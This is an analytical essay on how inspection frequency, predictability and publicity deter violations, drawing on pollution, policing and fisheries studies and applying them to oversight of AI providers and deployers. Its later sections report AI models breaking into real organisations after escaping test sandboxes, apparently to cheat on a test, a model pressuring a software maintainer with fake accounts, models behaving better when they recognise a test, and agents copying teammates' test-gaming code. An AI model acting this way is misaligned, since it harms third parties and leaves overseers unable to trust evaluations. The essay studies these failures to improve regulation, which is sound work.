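Research on crime suggests the same. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity. His later work *Deterrence* narrows this to the certainty of being caught. According to a National Institute of Justice bulletin on his work, even draconian punishment is an ineffective deterrent when people think they are unlikely to be caught.

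Evidence from paper mills suggests that enormous fines don't fully make up for rare inspections. In Becker's condition, doubling the fine exactly offsets halving the chance of detection. But Shimshack and Ward estimated that a 1% larger fine reduced violations in the state by 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7%. Whether the regulator had fined anyone at all mattered far more than the size of the fine.

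Nagin's conclusion needs some adjustment for companies. An arrest is unpleasant and embarrassing even if no punishment follows, but the mills ignored formal notices that carried no fine. Getting caught apparently deters a firm only if it costs the firm money. The penalty doesn't have to be ruinous, since penalties of around $40,000 or $50,000 were enough to change the behavior of other firms across a city or a state. Nobody has tested whether a €300 million fine on one AI provider would deter the others more strongly or for longer.

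Democratic senators released data showing that OSHA conducted 20% fewer inspections in 2025 and issued 42% fewer fines for severe violations, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026). That works out to about 27% fewer such fines per inspection. If other employers mainly notice the fines, deterrence has probably weakened by more than the drop in inspections suggests.

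### The conditions behind the good results

Firms changed their behavior when they learned that another firm had been fined. The mills knew about fines in their own state, and firms near those fined by OSHA read about the fines in the newspaper. Routine inspections, which got no publicity, had no detectable effect on other companies. An inspectorate that settles cases without publicity, for instance through the "technical compliance dialogues" that the EU's AI Office prefers, loses most of this effect on other firms.

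Most of the firms and taxpayers also expected to deal with the same authority again. Inspectors visited paper mills about once a year, and taxpayers file every year. Even so, the effect of a fine on other mills had more than halved by the second year, so a regulator would have to keep issuing fines to maintain its reputation.

It also helped that the outcomes people cared about were measurable. A mill's discharge can be compared with a limit, and injured workers' claims can be counted. Without such numbers, the researchers couldn't have measured the effects, and the regulators would have found it harder to prove and publicize violations.

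Hardly any of these studies involved a chance of inspection as small as OSHA's. The mills were under almost constant observation, and the Danish letters threatened at least a 50% chance of an audit. The exception is the workplaces near a publicized violator, which improved a great deal without much chance of a visit, but apparently only where workers had the power to make bad publicity damaging. So a small chance of inspection can change conduct, but there is little evidence that it does so on its own.

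### An experiment for AI deployers

An AI inspectorate could test this directly. Employers' use of hiring software would be a good place to start, because the AI Act will require them to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps to decide about them. A tester can check that by applying for a job. The experiment might run as follows:

1. The inspectorate collects 1,440 names of employers from the customer lists of software vendors, and divides them at random into four groups of 360.
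2. It writes to three of the groups. The letters say that inspectors will visit 1%, 10% or 50% of the employers who received the same letter within a year. The fourth group gets no letter.
3. Inspectors make the promised visits, choosing employers by lottery. That takes about 4, 36 and 180 visits, or 220 in all.
4. A year later, testers who don't know which group an employer is in apply to all 1,440 and record whether each one tells them about the software.

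If 40% of employers without a letter broke the rule, groups of this size would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. The 1% group matters most for a small inspectorate, because if its employers improved as much as those in the 50% group, four visits would have achieved the same improvement as 180.

Within the 50% group, the inspectorate could also compare the 180 employers it visited with the 180 it didn't. This would measure the effect of the visit itself, but with so few employers it could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 percentage points or more. Both comparisons depend on the testers' applications. If the inspectorate relied on employers' own reports instead, it could wrongly conclude that inspections cause violations, a mistake Levine and his colleagues avoided by not relying on injury logs.

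Measuring the effect on employers outside the experiment requires a different design. If a company without a letter hears about its neighbor's inspection and improves too, the letters will seem to have had less effect than they did. The inspectorate would have to choose half of the regions or industries at random, publish its findings only there, and test employers in both halves that nobody had visited. Johnson's 2022 slides describe a similar ideal experiment for OSHA, in which the agency would choose at random which violators to issue press releases about. This design needs no additional inspections, but it needs many penalties, and AI inspectorates have issued very few.

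Disclosure is also an easy duty to fulfill. An employer that adds a sentence to its application form after a threatening letter might not spend €2 million on safety tests after the same letter, so the inspectorate would have to repeat the experiment with a more expensive rule.

Some inspectorates may need legal permission to inspect at random. When the mills that Shimshack and Ward studied were operating, American rules prohibited purely random inspections of water polluters, and regulators had to choose plants by location and the time since the last visit. Firms may also complain that a lottery is unfair, although OSHA ran one for years.

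No inspectorate seems to have run such an experiment on AI deployers. New York City relied on complaints, and the EU's authorities have barely started. The delay of the high-risk rules gives national authorities about a year to find out how many employers already tell applicants about their software. Without that baseline, they will struggle to tell whether the rules, the letters or the inspectors changed anything.

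## Whether inspections reveal ordinary conduct

The letters in that experiment would tell employers that an inspector might come within the year, but not when. An employer that knew the date could follow the rule only on that day, and the inspector would still record full compliance. A yearly visit is a fair test of a firm only if the firm behaves much the same that day as it does the rest of the year.

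### Cleaner air every sixth day

American counties must keep fine particles in the air below a legal limit, and those that exceed it can face tight restrictions on factories. Monitors are expensive to run, so many sites measure the air only once every six days. The EPA publishes the dates before each year begins.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites where air quality was measured one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter, and it disappeared when they had been far below the limit.

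If pollution at ground level varied by the same 7%, a monitored day would be about 5.5% cleaner than the average day. A monitor reading of 14.5, just within the limit, would then mean a true average of 15.3.

The gap is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for pollutants that had no legal limit. At 490 sites, officials shut down a monitor that had run every sixth day. The gap then closed because pollution rose on the former monitoring days, which means the unmonitored days had been the normal ones.

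Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate the brief improvements, since they suffer when a county fails and see the readings as they come in. On monitoring days, cities were 10% more likely to issue a pollution warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so warnings probably explain just part of the gap.

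Sites that measured every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. More frequent checks may therefore remove most of the problem, although Zou still found a response at three-day sites far from any daily monitor. In the early 1990s, daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, and monitoring every sixth day cost $21,000. Random dates would have been another solution, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative work of random scheduling. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) describes sites that still measure on a predictable schedule, some only every 12 days.

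### Moving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Inspectors can also be predictable in where they go. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Police there had hardly ever tested drivers for alcohol, and the researchers helped them run a campaign to do so. Each station chief listed the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations, chosen at random, then held every checkpoint at the best place on the best day of the week. Others moved their checkpoints among the three places on random days, and a control group held no checkpoints.

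During the campaign and the 90 days after it, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths by 25% across all the stations with checkpoints. Most of the improvement came from stations that moved them, where accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, though the figure for deaths is imprecise. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. (The paper's abstract gives 17% and 25% as the effects of moving checkpoints, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

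The number of drunk drivers the police caught would have been a misleading measure of success. At fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drivers per night over time, as they would have if people had stopped drinking and driving, but accidents did not fall significantly. Many drivers had probably switched to other roads. At moving checkpoints, the number caught per night held steady while accidents fell.

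Fixed checkpoints did have some effect on other roads. In a final round, police at 109 stations checked drivers at the second-best location. Stations whose earlier checkpoints had moved around caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than the control stations, and stations whose earlier checkpoints had all been on a different road caught 32% fewer. Some drivers who met a checkpoint on one road apparently expected checkpoints on other roads too.

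Banerjee and colleagues also simulated other campaigns, using a model of how drivers learn. If drivers had known from the start how intense the campaign would be and how long it would last, the best plan would have been a 20-day campaign with 90% of checkpoints on the main road. Moving checkpoints was better in Rajasthan because drivers began with little idea of what the police would do and learned quickly.

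### Fish sellers in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In 2015 its fisheries agency let researchers decide when inspectors would visit street markets. A vendor caught with hake there risked a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports the experiment, which divided 106 groups of vendors at random into three sets. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a regular schedule and 44 on days that varied from week to week, and did not visit the other 23. People posing as shoppers then tried to buy hake, so the results did not depend on what inspectors noticed.

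Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls where shoppers could buy hake by 19 percentage points. Visits on a regular schedule reduced it by 6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Vendors move between markets during the week, and those inspected on a regular schedule tended to sell hake at the markets the inspectors didn't visit.

Visiting more often did not help. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by 7, although that difference could also be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think that each visit led vendors to expect more, but also let them learn what inspectors overlook. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were hiding it. In Becker's terms, extra visits raised the inspection probability p and lowered the detection probability d. If a second weekly visit doubles p and halves d, the expected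 penalty p × d × F stays the same, but the agency pays for twice as many visits.

Unpredictable visits also cost more, because inspectors have to be on call for longer, and they aren't always the best choice for a very small inspectorate. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, an agency with too few inspectors to deter sales in two markets does better in the long run by concentrating on one, much as Kleiman recommended.

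### Random dates have to stay secret

An AI inspectorate might ask a provider for figures every month and check only some of them. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds to an auditor who checks four, chosen at random. A firm that knew which four would be checked reported honestly in those and exaggerated by five percentage points in the other eight, so the audits found nothing wrong. When the auditor kept the choice secret, the audits exposed the exaggeration.

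If the schedule were secret, a firm would have a 0.2% chance of escaping, assuming every check of a false report exposed it. There are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12 to check, and only one avoids all eight false reports. Burnat and Davidson did not fit the simulation to real firms, so an inspectorate can't use it to estimate how many would behave this way.

The auditor also needs enough data in each round. If a firm reports a rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and nearly 10 points with 100. A five-point exaggeration would therefore be detectable with 1,000 cases but not with 100. Burnat and Davidson suggest flagging any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases, where the margin is just over 4 points.

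### The same kitchen at nine and at four

The result of a surprise visit still depends on who makes it and at what time of day. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) studied thousands of food safety inspections. Inspectors recorded fewer violations the longer they had spent inspecting that day, and when a visit was likely to run past the end of their usual workday. After visiting a place with poor or worsening hygiene, they recorded more violations at the next one.

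*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) quantifies these effects. It is an earlier draft, and the published version measures time spent inspecting instead of the number of visits, so the published figures may differ.

| Circumstance | Change in violations recorded |
| --- | --- |
| Each earlier inspection that day | −3.15% |
| The visit may run past the usual end of the workday | −5.07% |
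| Each additional violation found at the previous establishment | +1.51% |

On these figures, an inspector who visits a kitchen fourth in the day, near the end of her shift, records about 14% fewer violations than she would have first thing in the morning. The draft's checks suggest that inspectors weren't simply leaving the cleaner places until last.

Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* uses data from 12,017 inspections to estimate how many more violations inspectors would record under better schedules. If managers removed both end-of-day effects and doubled the extra strictness that follows a bad inspection, inspectors would record 2.69 violations per visit instead of 2.42, or 11% more. No manager could arrange all of that, but limiting each inspector's daily visits would achieve part of it, often at no extra cost.

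Inspectors also find less at places they know. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, examined 426,831 unannounced restaurant inspections in Florida. Inspectors on their first visit to a restaurant recorded 27% more violations than those who had been there before. Part of the gap arose because inspectors care about different things and restaurants fix whatever the last one complained about. After allowing for this, Jin and Lee still found that a new inspector recorded 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They think inspectors search everywhere the first time and later go straight to known problems. Bribery is a less likely explanation, since only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine and a separate office set the amount.

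### The cost of finding half as much

A lower detection probability means that an inspectorate needs more visits to deter the same firm. The firm in the earlier examples saves €2 million by skipping safety checks and risks a €15 million fine, so the inspection rate has to be at least 2 ÷ (d × 15):

| Detection probability d | Inspection rate needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 27% |
| 43% (the tired inspector, with 14% fewer findings) | 31% |
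| 25% | 53% |
| 12.5% | 107%, or more than one visit a year |

Halving d doubles the required inspection rate. With 1,000 such firms, the inspectorate would need to make 533 visits a year instead of 267. If it can't commit to a rate in advance, as in Tsebelis's inspection game, halving d also doubles the share of firms that violate, from 20% to 40%.

Predictability probably matters more than fatigue. A tired inspector needs about 16% more visits to deter the same firm. But if half of all violators learn of a visit in time to behave well for the day, d, the chance that a visit catches a violator, falls from 50% to 25%, and the inspectorate needs twice as many visits.

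### When a model recognizes a test

An AI model can infer that it is probably being inspected even when nobody announces the inspection, because its training text includes descriptions of AI tests and test scenarios can look artificial in ways that real requests don't. It may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Volkswagen deliberately programmed cars to run cleaner during emissions tests, but training can produce similar behavior in a model without anybody intending it.

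Developers describe their own tests of a model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model recognized many of the company's tests of its conduct as tests, and generally behaved unusually well when it did. In one set of automated tests, the model wrote in about 13% of transcripts that it might be in a test. It may have recognized tests in more transcripts than that, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

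How much this matters depends on the share of tests the model recognizes. Call that share r, and suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test and normally otherwise. Then

failure rate in tests = (1 − r) × failure rate in ordinary use

If r is 13%, a true failure rate of 1% appears as 0.87% in tests, which hardly matters. If r is 90%, it appears as 0.1%, and the model looks ten times as safe as it is.

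*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in October 2026, reports results that are harder to interpret. During a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When its staff later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

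The attack rates alone don't show whether the newer models are safer or only better at recognizing the scenario. Recognition could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if it does things in what it takes for a simulation that it would never do to a real person. The replay is some evidence against that explanation for Mythos 5, provided the model believed what it was told.

### Testing the version people use

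Even if a model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere, customers may get a different system from the one tested. A deployment combines a model with the deployer's instructions, the tools the model can use, and filters that block some requests and answers. The provider or the deployer can change any of these overnight without changing the product's name.

The institute's July test ran with internet access on and the safeguards against cyberattacks off. That is a sensible way to learn what a model might do if its safeguards failed, but most customers use a more restricted version. Differences between the version tested and the version in use can also make a product look safer than it is. A tester with an ordinary Anthropic account would have encountered the filters against biological weapons that the company had switched off for about 50,000 contractors.

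An audit report should state which model, instructions, tools and filters the auditor tested. An inspector could then compare that list with records of what was running on a few past dates chosen at random. If the two differ, the audit may be weak evidence of what users experienced.

### Ways to see the other 364 days

The experiments in Chile and Rajasthan are good evidence for unannounced inspections. An AI inspector could copy the Chilean shoppers by opening an ordinary customer account and using the product at random times. This prevents the company from preparing, and it tests the version that customers get. But random timing doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test by the content of the request.

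Stored records of ordinary use avoid that problem, since the requests in them came from real users, and they let inspectors examine far more time. An annual visit that examines only the present covers one day in 365. If the company has to keep six months of records, the visit covers about half the year. It covers 8% with 30 days of records, the period Anthropic is moving toward for its most capable models.

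No experiment seems to have tested whether examining stored records makes AI companies behave better. Zou's satellite data are a useful parallel, because they let him check days when nobody on the ground was measuring. Anthropic searched its old transcripts and found all four incidents it already knew about, which suggests that such searches can work on a large scale. But the inspector has to choose the dates and the sample. The inspector must also check that the records are complete, because no sample would have included the Anthropic employee whose AI use went unlogged.

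In Florida, new inspectors found at least 13% more violations, which supports rotating inspectors. Rotation can't fix an auditor's conflict of interest, though, and it wastes some of what an inspector has learned about a complicated system. Few people can examine a leading AI company, so an inspectorate might keep its regular inspector there and send a newcomer for every fourth visit. If the newcomer regularly finds more, the regular inspector has probably stopped looking in some places.

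Data that the firm doesn't control can show whether inspections reveal its ordinary conduct. In Rajasthan, accident records showed that the fixed checkpoints had failed, and the police's own count of drivers caught would have hidden that failure. When the regulated party runs the instruments, even missing data can be suspicious. Mu, Rubin and Zou found in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* that an air monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities had forecast high pollution. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

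Outside data on a hiring tool could come from testers who apply for jobs with matched résumés. For an AI agent, the data could come from logs kept by other organizations whose computers it has contacted. Such data often arrive slowly, and it can be hard to prove that a particular AI system caused a harm. They are better for checking whether inspections miss problems than for replacing inspections.

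Current laws allow some of these remedies:

| Remedy | What the law allows |
| --- | --- |
| Unannounced checks | Under EU product rules from 2019, national authorities can inspect without notice and obtain products under a cover identity. The AI Act lets them do both remotely. When the AI Office demands access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation, it has to give its reasons and a deadline, so the provider is warned. |
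| Stored records | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and authorities can demand them from providers. New York City's hiring audits must use data from real use of the tool if there is enough. |
| Rotation | EU authorities can rotate their own staff. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of very large online platforms, lets the same firm audit a platform for up to ten years in a row. |
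| Outside data | EU authorities can act on complaints from the public. The incident reports required by the EU, California and New York come from the companies themselves. |

The logging duty takes effect with the rest of the high-risk rules in December 2027, and it doesn't require providers of general-purpose chatbots to keep users' conversations. California's SB 53 creates no program of routine inspections, announced or not. Under Illinois's coming audit rule, a developer that knows when the auditors are due could prepare for them as American counties did for the sixth day. The auditors could reduce that risk by requesting records from several earlier dates that they choose only after they arrive.

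## Whether lessons from factories hold for AI deployments

Almost all the evidence on inspections comes from factories, kitchens, roads and tax returns. An inspector who finds a dirty kitchen learns little about the kitchen next door. But an inspector who finds a fault in an AI model has probably found it in every deployment that uses the model. Such differences make AI easier to oversee in some ways and harder in others:

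| Feature of AI | How it helps overseers | How it makes their work harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many deployments share a few models | One finding can apply to thousands of deployments | A fault appears in all of them at once |
| Providers can update every copy they host | One correction can reach all users | Each update can make earlier findings out of date |
| Software can log every use | Inspectors can examine past days | People harmed don't see the logs, and may never complain because they don't know AI was involved |
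| A few large companies provide the models | Inspectors know whom to question | Thousands of deployers add their own data, tools and instructions |
| AI systems work very fast | Inspectors can repeat a test cheaply | Damage can spread before anyone looks |

### How much a sample reveals when deployments share models

Suppose an inspectorate examines 1,000 deployments, 100 on each of ten models, to find out how often AI deployments in general break a rule. Deployments on the same model tend to pass or fail together. The within-model correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if sharing a model makes no difference, and 1 if deployments on the same model always get the same result. A sample of n deployments, with m on each model, carries about as much information as

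n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent cases. If ρ is 0.5, that is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20.

If a tenth of the sample broke the rule, 1,000 independent cases would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With 20, the margin is about 13 points, so the inspectorate could say little more than that the true rate is probably below a quarter. Examining more deployments of the same ten models hardly helps:

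| Deployments examined per model | Total examined | Equivalent number of independent cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 |

The inspectorate could have stopped at 100 examinations and learned nearly as much. It would learn more by examining more models, since 100 examinations spread over 50 models give about as much information as 67 independent cases.

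These figures apply to conclusions about AI models in general, including next year's. If the ten models are the only ones in use and have equal market shares, the sample covers them all, so differences between models no longer add uncertainty. The 1,000 examinations then measure the current violation rate about as precisely as 2,000 independent cases would.

Shared models make it much easier to find and fix faults in the models. Suppose 100,000 deployments are split equally among the ten models, and a fault in one model affects all its deployments. If each examination of that model has a 50% chance of noticing the fault, five examinations per model, or 50 in total, give a 97% chance of finding it, as long as inspectors don't all miss it for the same reason. The provider can then fix the model and correct all 10,000 of its deployments at once.

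Deployers' own mistakes are different because each deployer makes them separately, so ρ is close to zero. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 deployers have set up their systems badly, for instance by giving a hiring tool records from years when the firm hired few women. A random sample of 1,000 deployments would estimate the 1% fault rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But it would find only about ten of the faulty deployments, and correcting those would leave about 990 uncorrected.

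Deployers therefore resemble factories more than providers do, and an inspectorate has to rely mainly on general deterrence to change deployers' conduct. Providers are few enough to question one by one. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to a report cited in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The AI Office has about two enforcement staff for each provider that received a request.

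The same correlation makes a bad year much worse. If 1,000 deployments on separate models each have a 1% chance of a serious fault, about ten will have one, and the number will almost never exceed 20. If all 1,000 use one model with a 1% chance of a serious fault, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that they all fail together. The average is ten in both cases, but an inspectorate that had seen no failures for years could easily conclude that the shared model was safe.

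### Findings that go out of date

A sawmill may keep the same saw for years, but a provider can replace its model overnight. Suppose replacements come at random times, after an average of L months, and each one invalidates earlier findings. The chance that a finding still describes the system in use after t months is then e^(−t ÷ L):

| Average life of a model | Finding still holds after 3 months | Finding still holds after a year |
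| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 88% | 61% |
| 6 months | 61% | 14% |
| 3 months | 37% | 2% |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because a new model often inherits faults from the old one. Inspectors can also keep the tests that exposed a fault and run them on every new version. Software makes this easy, whereas a workplace inspector has to go back to the sawmill.

The law doesn't make clear when a provider must reassess a model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that EU rules require providers of the most advanced models to reassess them after a "material" change, but let the provider decide what is material. California and New York require regular reports without defining which changes between reports require an update.

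### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had deliberately reduced their safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Stan reported that they then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test.

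The intruding agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI seems to have discovered its own part only several days later. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

Two days after that, Anthropic began searching its own records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. A fourth came to light later. The Claude models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments.

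| Model | What it did | What it did once there were signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Continued, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Concluded that it was still in a simulation, and continued |
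| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

These cases are good evidence that logs make AI deployments easier to investigate than factories. Anthropic found break-ins in about a day that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But the logs had existed all along, and nobody had checked them for this problem. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

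Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations that its models had broken into. Neither had noticed the break-in, so an inspectorate that relied on complaints would not have heard from them.

Inspections would also have come too late to prevent the damage. The malicious package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Even New York's coming 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much longer than that. The public registry where Claude had published the package removed it automatically, but by then the code had already run inside a company that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had any dealings with. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from different organizations interact, failures can arise that no single organization's controls can reach, though this case involved only one AI agent and a public website.

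Several providers can also have similar failures. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. Google and the other two providers had all asked models to hack in environments that turned out not to be sealed. The ten models in the sampling example may be less independent than the calculation assumes, because their developers test them in similar ways.

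OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own incidents within three days, before any regulator had fined anyone. OSHA's press releases also changed conduct at other firms, probably because those firms feared exposure, but Anthropic seems to have responded mainly to new information about what could go wrong. This suggests that a regulator could achieve a lot by circulating accounts of incidents quickly.

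Inspectors should be careful about applying a finding from one version of a model to the next. The newest of the three Claude models, a research model, was the only one that stopped, so an inspector who had studied only Opus 4.7 would have wrongly expected it to continue. Anthropic says the difference fits a pattern of newer models behaving better, but warns that these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison.

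### Whether the EU's AI Act covers testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Hugging Face breach therefore fell into what a *New York Times* report, summarized by Uuk, called a murky area for enforcement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar quoted by Soares, calls the Act "product legislation" and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

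The European Commission takes a broader view, saying that providers of the most advanced models must manage serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model," starting with its main training run. Its notice on enforcement includes loss of control and cyberattacks among those risks. On this reading, a test that goes wrong can be evidence that the company failed to assess risks as required, even if the law doesn't regulate the test itself.

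That argument seems strongest for models already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, took part in the breach. If Europeans could already buy Sol, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was testing the model before release. The argument is harder to make for the other model, which OpenAI (2026) describes as an internal research prototype it never meant to release.

The Commission has moved slowly. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, and Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that its talks with both companies were already under way by 1 August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the EU was investigating them. The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information,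 according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) says formal investigations could open that month or in January. If the replies leave gaps, the Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model directly, according to Lawfare.

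About four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. If models last six months on average, a finding made in July would have had a 47% chance of still applying to the model in use. OpenAI had already deactivated its prototype by 28 July. The Office may learn more by investigating how the companies seal and monitor their test environments, since those practices probably change more slowly than the models.

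Reporting rules have also worked poorly. Soares writes that OpenAI didn't file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. OpenAI did report another case, in which its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on an abandoned German wiki over two months, some of them messages to one another. The Commission wouldn't say when it received that report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

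The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that an abandoned wiki full of AI messages isn't clearly a security breach or a serious harm. No US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026).

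### Models that never leave the company

A law that applies only when a company sells a model would never have covered OpenAI's prototype. Companies also use unreleased models for everyday work such as writing code. Kwon and Casper point out that internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's code and computers. Some are "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request.

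An internal model doesn't attract the complaints, news stories and tests by outside researchers that a faulty public chatbot does, so regulators can't easily learn that the model exists. They may need an investigation to get the information required to start one. In Becker's terms, the inspection probability p is close to zero however large the fine is.

Kwon and Casper compared three laws and one federal bill as they stood in January 2026:

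| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, once a company puts a system into service for its own use | Exempts systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the company uses the model "extensively" | Doesn't define "extensively," and asks for summaries of risks rather than test data |
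| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on similar terms | Developers must register, but don't have to list their internal systems |
| Proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Regulators could enforce it only after an outside release | Regulators could demand code and data, but would have to know which company to ask |

Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues that the EU's AI Act applies as soon as a company uses a system internally. It may also apply when a foreign developer's European staff use the output of a system that runs abroad. If this is right, the Act covers a prototype that writes a company's software, but probably not one that the company is still testing. A company could obscure this difference by calling ordinary work an experiment.

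Even where they cover internal use, the three American measures give regulators no reliable way to find hidden systems. California and New York require quarterly summaries but have no independent way to verify them. Inspectors could check these summaries, as they could audit reports, against records from randomly chosen past days. If a company kept complete records, this would show whether it had left out a model.

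### What a fine can change

Fines affect AI models only through the changes companies make in response, such as to training, safeguards, test environments or monitoring. Under Becker's condition, the expected fine must exceed the cost of those changes.

The condition also assumes that the company knows it is breaking a rule. Anthropic didn't know that its test environment was connected to the internet, so it never weighed a fine against the cost of closing the connection. The threat of a fine could still have led it to check. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of trouble, without waiting for a regulator.

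A company may also respond without solving the problem. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher quoted by Soares, notes that a provider can announce that it has switched to another model. He suggests that regulators could instead restrict models' internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems. Inspectors could then repeat the failed test before lifting the restriction.

Companies may also dispute blame. Under the EU's rules on product liability, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Gori asks whether this argument should be enough for an AI company whose system escapes, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. If courts accepted this argument, companies would have less reason to spend money on containment.

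### Cheating that spreads among agents

Factory inspectors rely on other managers hearing about a fine and deciding to comply. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested something similar in 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents built on six commercial models.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code could not pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to report a task that they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Some agents could see a record of their teammates' code, which the system had labeled as accepted or rejected. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, were:

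| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The audit note is the closest thing here to OSHA's press releases, since it tells agents that someone else was caught and penalized. When tested, it reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, a relative drop of 29%, whereas an OSHA press release reduced violations at neighboring workplaces by 73%. Agents that read about the penalty also cheated far more often than agents that never saw a cheat, although those figures come from separate experiments.

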